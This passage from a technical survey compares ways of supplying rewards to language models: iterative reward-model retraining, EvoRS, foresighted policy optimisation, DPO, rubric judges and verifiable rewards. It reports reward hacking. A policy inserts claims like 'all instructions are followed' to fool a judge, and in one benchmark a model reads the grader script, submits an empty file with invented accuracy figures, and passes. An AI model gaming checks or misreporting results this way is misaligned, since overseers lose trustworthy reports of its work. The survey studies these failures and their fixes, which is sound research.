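Long responses make this much worse. Suppose the current policy makes every token in a pair of 100-token responses 5% more likely than the SFT model did. The weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes every token in another pair 5% less likely, that pair's weight is about 0.00004. A handful of pairs can then dominate the whole loss, and the result depends heavily on which pairs happened to be in the dataset. This is the variance problem. Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the extra loss caused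 by having too few labels, and part of it is proportional to the largest possible weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. To cancel out a largest weight of 17,000, a developer would need about 300 million times as many labels. (The actual error may be much smaller than the limit.)

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues bring the weights close to 1 by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01 and 0.00004 into 0.99. They also compare the current policy with a mixture that is 90% SFT model and 10% current policy, which limits each weight to 10 even before they apply the exponent. This solves the variance problem, but a pair that should have a weight of 17,000 then counts almost the same as any other.

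They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 responses. Each time, they also reset the value model and measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model, since the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. The table shows how often a gold reward model rated each policy's responses above reference responses.

| Policy and task | SFT model | DPO | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
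|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

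Retraining the reward model twice beat ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat. Retraining also helped when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the labels and judged the results. In that test, the win rate on summaries was 70.4% with retraining and 57.0% with PPO.

However, the weights may have contributed little to this. In a separate run on summaries, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so moving the reference point accounts for about two thirds of the largest gain. Making the weights less uniform didn't help. The win rate was 72.2% with a power of 0.03, which turns 17,000 into 1.34, and 74.3% with a power of 0.001.

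The remaining gain could come from retraining itself. A newly trained reward model probably makes slightly different mistakes, so the policy can no longer gain reward by exploiting the old model's mistakes. Retraining with every importance weight set to 1 would test this. For now, the results are good evidence for moving the KL reference and weak evidence for importance weighting.

The full weights did work in Ackermann and colleagues' two-dimensional toy problem, where the policy came close to optimal after three stages. The weights vary much less there because the policy chooses a point on a plane, so calculating them doesn't require multiplying hundreds of token probabilities together.

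The method also requires the SFT model's probability for every labelled response. A developer who has bought labels on responses from other companies' models, or downloaded a public dataset, usually can't calculate these probabilities.

### Having AI models revise the reward

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the reward automatically every five training steps. The reward comes from a generative reward model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scores responses against written criteria. The revisions leave the model's parameters fixed but can change its criteria, how its judgements are turned into scores, and how several scores combine into one reward. Li and colleagues represent these three parts as a graph of scoring steps, which they call a Reward-DAG. At the start of training, the graph has a single scoring step, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

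At each revision, another language model, GPT-5.4, acts as the designer. It examines recent responses and the scores from every step in the graph, looking for responses that earn high rewards without doing the task properly, new kinds of response that the criteria don't cover, and scores so similar that the policy can't learn from them. Then it tries to find the cause. Similar scores, for example, might mean that the criteria are too vague or that the judge gives nearly everything a high mark. If the cause is unclear, the reward stays as it is.

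Otherwise, the designer proposes several small changes. The current reward and each proposed version score the same set of recent responses, so any difference in scores must come from the change. Li and colleagues adopt the version that best corrects the problem, as long as it leaves the rewards for good responses intact and still gives different scores to responses to the same prompt. If no version does, they keep the current one. The designer also records what worked to guide later revisions.

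The scoring method can matter as much as the criteria. In a test on 20 responses with problems such as invented authorities, ordinary scoring gave an average of 0.71 out of 1. A checklist of requirements gave 0.96, because a response can meet every requirement and still cite an expert who doesn't exist. Deducting points for specific flaws gave 0.42. A developer who only added another item to the checklist might barely change the reward for such responses.

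Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter policy on writing and roleplay. They compared EvoRS with rewards that used fixed criteria and with methods that change only the criteria. The table shows quality out of 100, averaged over three AI judges, and the percentage of responses with known signs of reward hacking.

| Training reward | Writing quality | Reward hacking in writing | Roleplay quality | Reward hacking in roleplay |
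|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| General criteria plus new ones based on the policy's responses | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria based on comparisons of responses | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

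On roleplay, training with EvoRS raised the policy's score by 4.8 points, while training with every other method lowered it. On writing, EvoRS beat the best alternative by only half a point, but its policy showed far fewer signs of reward hacking.

A run that used the final version of the reward from the beginning scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on roleplay, so the final version can't explain the improvement by itself. The order of the revisions apparently mattered too. This fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. The reward may have to draw different distinctions for an early policy than for a later one.

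All the new supervision in EvoRS comes from AI models. GPT-5.4 judges what has gone wrong, and Qwen3.5-27B provides the scores. The method can therefore correct flaws that GPT-5.4 recognises, such as invented sources, but it cannot detect that users have grown tired of a style or that both models favour something people dislike. The final judges were also AI models, so they could share such a preference and miss the problem. A developer could check for this by having people compare responses from before and after each revision, which would take far fewer labels than training a reward model.

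### How a policy can influence its next reward model

New labels and automatic updating both rely on responses from the current policy, so the policy affects what the next reward model learns. For example, if the policy no longer admits ignorance, labellers have no chance to prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented fact. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this influence can make repeated retraining fail.

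They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing responses, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on them. If *ω* stands for the policy's parameters and *φ* for the reward model's, the problem is

$$\max_{\omega}\; J\big(\omega, \phi^*(\omega)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \phi^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\omega, \phi)$$

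Here *J* is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and *L* is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. Changing the policy affects *J* in two ways:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \omega} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\omega}$$

∂*J*/∂*ω* is the effect with the reward model held fixed, the only effect PPO accounts for. The product after the plus sign is the effect of changing the next reward model, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. They prove that accounting for this second effect is the same as adding a correction to each response's reward. The correction estimates how training on that response would change the average reward of all the policy's responses.

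Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that considers how its responses will affect the retrained reward model would usually be safer, even though it could manipulate that model. If the reward model overrates a response, accurate labels on that response will lower its score in the next round, so a policy that looks ahead has less reason to produce it. Ordinary training ignores this later drop and optimizes for the current score. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on its responses reinforces those errors.

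Retraining can reinforce an error even when the labels are accurate, and the reward model's limits seem to be an important part of the reason. A reward model that is too simple may correct one error only by making another. In Gauthier and colleagues' small experiments, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger one could make ordinary retraining work much better.

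Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate version of the correction to the reward. The exact version requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained to predict true quality *U* directly, the correction is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

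multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. The squared term measures how easily training can change the score. Suppose response A has a score of 3 but a true quality of 1, response B has a score and a true quality of 2.5, and the squared term is 0.5 for both. With a coefficient of 1, A's reward falls to 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, while B's stays at 2.5. Ordinary training prefers A, and FPO prefers B.

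True quality is normally unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that compares the last two reward models. If the latest retraining lowered A's score from 3.6 to 3.0, A was probably overrated, and the correction is −0.6. They derive similar corrections for reward models trained on preference pairs.

They first tested FPO on an artificial problem in which a policy had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space. With ordinary retraining, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while with FPO it settled there. But this version of FPO used the true quality of each point in its correction, so the experiment shows only that the correction works when the true quality is known.

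They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt, used the reward model to select one, and learned to imitate the selected response. An unchanged copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preference labels. Another language model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
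|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the labeller's preferences, against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO using only successive reward models, against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger improvement is hard to interpret. That version of FPO consulted the labeller while choosing among the eight responses, which ordinary retraining could not do, so better information could explain much of its lead. The version that a developer could use won by a small margin, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties. These win rates also don't show that ordinary retraining had collapsed, since a policy can improve and still lose to a better one.

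The reward model in this experiment was also unusually limited, because Gauthier and colleagues trained only its final layer. That kind of restriction made collapse likely in their small experiments, and a large reward model trained in full might be much less vulnerable. Their proof doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the reward model has a single best set of parameters for any data, which is generally untrue of large neural networks.

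Developers can reduce the policy's influence in simpler ways, such as keeping old labels in the training data and including responses from other models. Bai and colleagues did both, and pooling old and new labels also worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The policy has more influence over EvoRS, which tests each proposed revision on the policy's recent responses. If the policy has stopped writing some kind of good response, a revision could start to underrate such responses and still pass the test. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. The designer could test revisions on a fixed set of human-labeled responses from other sources, which the policy can't change.

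## Do methods without a separate reward model avoid these problems?

A developer who drops the separate reward model still needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones. DPO uses preference pairs, other methods use a general language model as a judge, and methods with verifiable rewards use a program. Each removes some of the four drawbacks, but none removes all four for every task.

### How DPO makes the policy its own reward model

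Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the objective that PPO maximises, the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength *β*. For any reward *r*, an exact formula gives the best policy:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

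The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy can do better, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

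The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *π* equals *π_r*.

The formula is useless as a direct recipe, because nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*). It has a term for every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward instead:

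$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The table shows a prompt with only three possible responses and *β* = 1, where *Z*(*x*) is easy to calculate.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the best policy | Log of the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 52.9% | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29.2% | −0.03 |
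| C | 0 | 50% | 17.9% | −1.03 |

Every log-ratio is 1.03 lower than the reward, and 1.03 is log *Z*(*x*). The log-ratios of A and B differ by 1, exactly as their rewards do. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. Substituting the log-ratios into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

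$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the loss that trains a reward model, except that it adjusts the policy's own parameters. The quantity *r̂* is the implicit reward, and a conventional reward model's score is an explicit reward.

With *β* = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 1 when the policy has raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Making each token of a 200-token preferred response about 5% more likely is enough to do this. Each update increases the ratio, most strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

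In principle, DPO loses no expressive power by omitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio of some policy to the reference policy can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In their own experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues.

### What DPO saves, and what it still needs

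In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO needs no reward model or value model and skips the usually slow step of generating new responses during training. With seven-billion-parameter models and the byte counts assumed earlier, DPO needs 126 GB of memory, compared with 252 GB for PPO, mostly because it has no value model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) advises developers to choose PPO only if they can afford four to eight times the training cost.

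DPO still needs preference labels, however, which are usually the larger expense when people write them.

DPO removes the size gap between the policy and the reward model, because the policy and the implicit reward are one network. Staleness is harder to avoid, because the pairs in a fixed dataset come from the SFT model or other companies' models, and the policy soon writes responses unlike any of them. An old reward model scores such responses inaccurately, but DPO doesn't score them at all.

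The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the policy starts by giving both responses in a pair a probability of 10%, and ends by giving the preferred one 5% and the other 0.5%. The loss falls because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the other. But the policy has moved 14.5 percentage points of probability to responses nobody has labelled, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are good.

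### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of *β* for each method and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

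As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, much as they do when PPO exploits a reward model. When a low *β* let the policy move far from the reference model, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model did worst, and IPO was the most resistant to this decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also fitted these win rates well.

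This was surprising because the policy had no separate proxy to exploit. The 2024 paper's explanation is that preference data leaves the policy underdetermined. In its simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking it below. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives each of them 1% and the unlabelled third response 98%.

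Developers also couldn't rely on the implicit reward to find the best point to stop training, because among models of the same size, its accuracy on preference pairs had no visible relation to summary quality.

These experiments used small models from 2023, but newer work shows the same weakness. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a policy had to write sound settings in a strict format. After DPO training with a low *β*, it often broke the format on unfamiliar requests. A policy trained with GRPO followed the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because each badly formatted response immediately earned a reward of −1. This was an easy case for reinforcement learning because the reward came from a format check. A learned reward model might not have penalized every error.

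### How well implicit rewards generalise

The policy and the implicit reward in DPO are the same thing, so it matters how accurately the implicit reward scores responses outside its training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit rewards directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin is also the first author of the separate paper on reward variance.) They trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, each as both an explicit and an implicit reward model, using the same pairs and loss. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs.

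| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

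The implicit rewards were weakest when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of those eight responses, the explicit rewards were right every time and the implicit rewards about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

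An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings have similar representations, so training the model to score "Yes, I agree" highly also raises the score of "Absolutely". The implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each token. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for other first words, including "Absolutely", which can lower the reward of "Absolutely" even though the two responses mean the same thing.

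Another possible explanation for the gap in accuracy is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, although it produced no correct routes itself. The added difficulty of writing good responses therefore doesn't explain the gap.

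In the third row of the table, implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why, and the result makes any simple verdict hard to defend.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, includes one DPO model, Tulu 3 8B. Its implicit reward had a pairwise accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 61.9% for an older explicit reward model of about the same size and 70.0% for one of the Skywork models. The models' training data differed, so the type of reward probably explains only part of the gap.

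### Why online DPO brings a judge back

Online DPO keeps the dataset from going out of date by having the current policy write new pairs during training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that this can beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limitations and neither can represent the ideal solution.

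But the new pairs need labels, and waiting for people to provide them would delay training just as it would with PPO, so developers normally use a model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses prompted language models, while Raychev and colleagues trained judges for the purpose. Either way, the labeller is again a proxy that makes errors, takes compute to run and may have the same size gap. Although the responses are always fresh, the judge can still become less accurate on them as the policy changes.

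Some researchers have brought back a separate model while keeping training offline. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) first trains an explicit preference model, with the same architecture as the policy, on the labelled pairs, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities. Unlike a single label, these probabilities can distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference, but the developer again has to train two models.

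### Prompted judges and written rubrics

A developer can also use a general language model to grade each response without training it for the task. The developer can prompt the model for an overall score or give it a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum daily dose". With a rubric, the reward is usually the share of the criteria that the response meets, weighted by importance. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets only the first and last earns 0.7.

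Scoring responses against written criteria removes the need to collect a preference dataset and train a reward model, and the developer can change the standard by editing a sentence. Writing criteria for thousands of prompts is a lot of work, though language models now do much of it. Scoring also takes more compute, since the judge is often a large model that generates an explanation for its judgment on each criterion.

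The judge can still be wrong, and the policy can still learn to exploit it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to pass those responses. The researchers stopped this by adding two criteria under which the judge checked for such tricks. They had also fine-tuned the judge to agree better with people, so it was no longer just a prompted model.

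Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

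Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three frontier models rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the frontier models before training | Newly credited criteria that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
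| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

So although the judge seemed right about five times in six, it was wrong about most of what the policy was learning by the end of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

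Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did. This fits the evidence that a judge's quality matters more than its size relative to the policy.

The two judges also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. A stronger judge makes these errors less often but doesn't eliminate them.

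An accurate judge can't make up for a bad rubric, either. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the policy's answers to medical questions before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

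The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The policy learned to write long answers that covered everything. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward inclusion, which may be why HealthBench scores kept rising.

The experiment doesn't show that developers should use judges without rubrics. No policy was trained against the judges' overall impressions, and such training might have exposed a different weakness. The final verdicts also came from language models, and each condition had only one training run.

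Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same responses without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking around when the frontier models' grades peaked. The weak judge's scores gave no such warning, because they were still rising at the end.

A prompted judge can go stale like any other fixed reward. When Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on roleplay with fixed criteria for each prompt, its quality fell from 64.5 to 62.0. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter judge with a specialised eight-billion-parameter one gave almost the same result, 62.8, so the judge's size was probably not the main problem. A developer can rewrite a faulty criterion in minutes, but noticing the fault is harder. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and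 Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that researchers working on better judges still simply trust them, and it provides a way to plant known biases in a judge and test whether developers can detect the resulting hacking.

### A policy that judges itself

The policy can also serve as its own judge. The developer needs no second model, and the judge is the same size as the policy and contains the same facts. The judge may also improve during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* finds that models that reason better also tend to be better judges, especially of mathematics and code.

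A policy that judges its own answers is still missing the facts it was missing when it wrote them. If it names the wrong designer for an obscure bridge because it wrongly associates that name with the place, it is likely to accept the name when asked to check the answer. Asking it ten times and taking a majority vote only removes random errors. If most of the votes repeat the same mistake, the wrong answer earns a reward and becomes more common.

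Developers also have to decide which version of the policy to use as the judge. A frozen copy can become outdated, while the current version changes with every update, and nothing stops training from making it more lenient towards its own style. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies that graded themselves with rubrics improved by their own standard, but stronger judges didn't always find an improvement. Self-judging is most plausible where checking an answer is easier than producing one, or where the judge has something the policy didn't have when answering, such as a search engine or a reference answer.

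### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

Programs can replace the judge when a task has a known answer. The best-known early example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards based only on rules. One rule compared answers to mathematics problems with known solutions or ran test cases on code, and another checked the format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

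DeepSeek said it avoided a neural reward model partly because retraining one takes extra resources, and partly because it had seen reward hacking, with policies exploiting such models in large-scale training. Its run generated about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512 each), roughly 21 times as many as an InstructGPT run. With that many attempts, a policy is likely to find even rare errors in a reward model.

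A rule of this kind takes little compute to run and has no parameters, so its size relative to the policy isn't a concern. It also doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same.

However, the rules checked only part of what makes a good response. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and nothing in the reward discouraged that. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance but made the text more readable.

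DeepSeek-R1 also had to write well and answer general questions, and for these tasks DeepSeek went back to learned reward models. To train one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. It trained a second reward model to recognise unsafe responses, using 106,000 labelled examples. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 plus an output layer for the score, so there was no size gap between the reward model and the policy. But its labels came from DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to the policy, and the two models may well have shared some errors.

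DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This was true even though the reward model was as large as the policy and had been trained on length-balanced data. DeepSeek had trained with its rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

Many requests have no such check. No program can decide whether a rejection letter is kind, a story is moving, or advice suits the person who asked for it. Some questions have a right answer, but nobody has written it down, or an expert would need days to establish it. Most checks also cover only the end result, so they may reward a lucky guess and give the policy no information about which step of a long solution went wrong.

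Policies can exploit programs as well. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models for this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, giving them tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines in an environment where shortcuts were available. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that the script never opened the trained model the task required. It submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures, and passed the check.

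Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took such a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which shares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pretrained model but had little reinforcement learning, did so 0.6% of the time. This gap suggests that reinforcement learning may encourage shortcuts, but the two DeepSeek models differ in all of their training after pretraining. Thaman also tested finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what happened during training.

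Many of these loopholes are easy to fix. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing the grader's files from places the model could read, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (an 88% relative reduction) without reducing success on the tasks. An engineer can read a checking script, find the flaw and fix it, but nobody can do this with the six billion parameters of a reward model.

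### The case for keeping a separate reward model

A separate reward model trained on labelled pairs can score millions of unlabelled responses to new prompts, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset learns only from the labelled pairs. *GIFT* (2025) adds that a reward model gives each response a continuous score, which carries more information than a choice between two responses. *DDO-RM* (2026) emphasises that developers can reuse the reward model. The same model can train several policies, select the best of many responses, filter data and label pairs for DPO.

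Developers can also test a separate reward model for a bias towards length or flattery before training a policy against it, and replace it if it fails. If the policy later shows an odd habit, they can look for the source by comparing the reward model's scores for responses with and without that habit, as OpenAI did with the goblins. With DPO, a developer can calculate the implicit reward of any response, but this isn't an independent check, because a policy that has learned to flatter will also give flattery a high implicit reward.

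Shi and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly but the policy can't represent the ideal policy. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. They mention InstructGPT as a case where the reward model may be the weaker of the two, so having a reward model smaller than the policy is a reason to favour DPO.

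Real datasets are limited, however, and with limited data a reward model can need far fewer labels than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which only *k* of a response's *d* features affect its quality. With *n* labels, DPO's error is at least proportional to *d*/*n*, while a reward model trained to rely on only a few features can reduce the error to about (*k* log *d*)/*n*. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, these come to 10,000/*n* and 92/*n*, so DPO would need roughly 100 times as many labels for the same error. The example is artificial, but it shows how a two-stage method can do better even when both methods could represent the right answer.

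In practice the difference has been much smaller. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with PPO and DPO on the same five datasets. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, though nearly all of this came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced the model's safety much more than PPO did. The dataset mattered more than the method, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five.

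Those models date from 2024 and descend from Llama 2, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) similarly concludes from several comparisons that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO but is hard to keep stable. In the 2025 experiments by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, DPO beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in three of six comparisons, but it lost all six to the version that retrained the reward model twice.

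A separate reward model therefore seems most worthwhile for a developer who will keep it up to date or who needs to score far more responses than people can label. DPO gives a developer with one good dataset and a small budget most of the benefit with much less work. Liu and colleagues also conclude, in their survey for statisticians, that the better choice depends on the data and on what the models can represent.

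| Method | Cost | Quality of the proxy | Size gap | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Preference labels, but no reward model, value model or new responses | Implicit reward, often less accurate when wording changes | None | The pairs age, and nothing scores new responses |
| Online DPO | Also needs new responses and a judge | As good as the judge | Possible, if the judge is small | Fresh pairs, but the judge can go stale |
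| Prompted judge | No preference dataset or training, but expensive scoring | Judge's errors, plus gaps in any rubric | Depends on the judge | Fixed criteria lose accuracy until someone revises them |
| Policy as its own judge | No second model | Shares the policy's errors | None | A frozen copy goes stale, and a changing one may grow lenient |
| Verifiable reward | Cheap to run once someone has supplied answers or tests | Nearly exact for what it checks, blind to the rest | Does not apply | Answers stay correct, but policies can discover loopholes |
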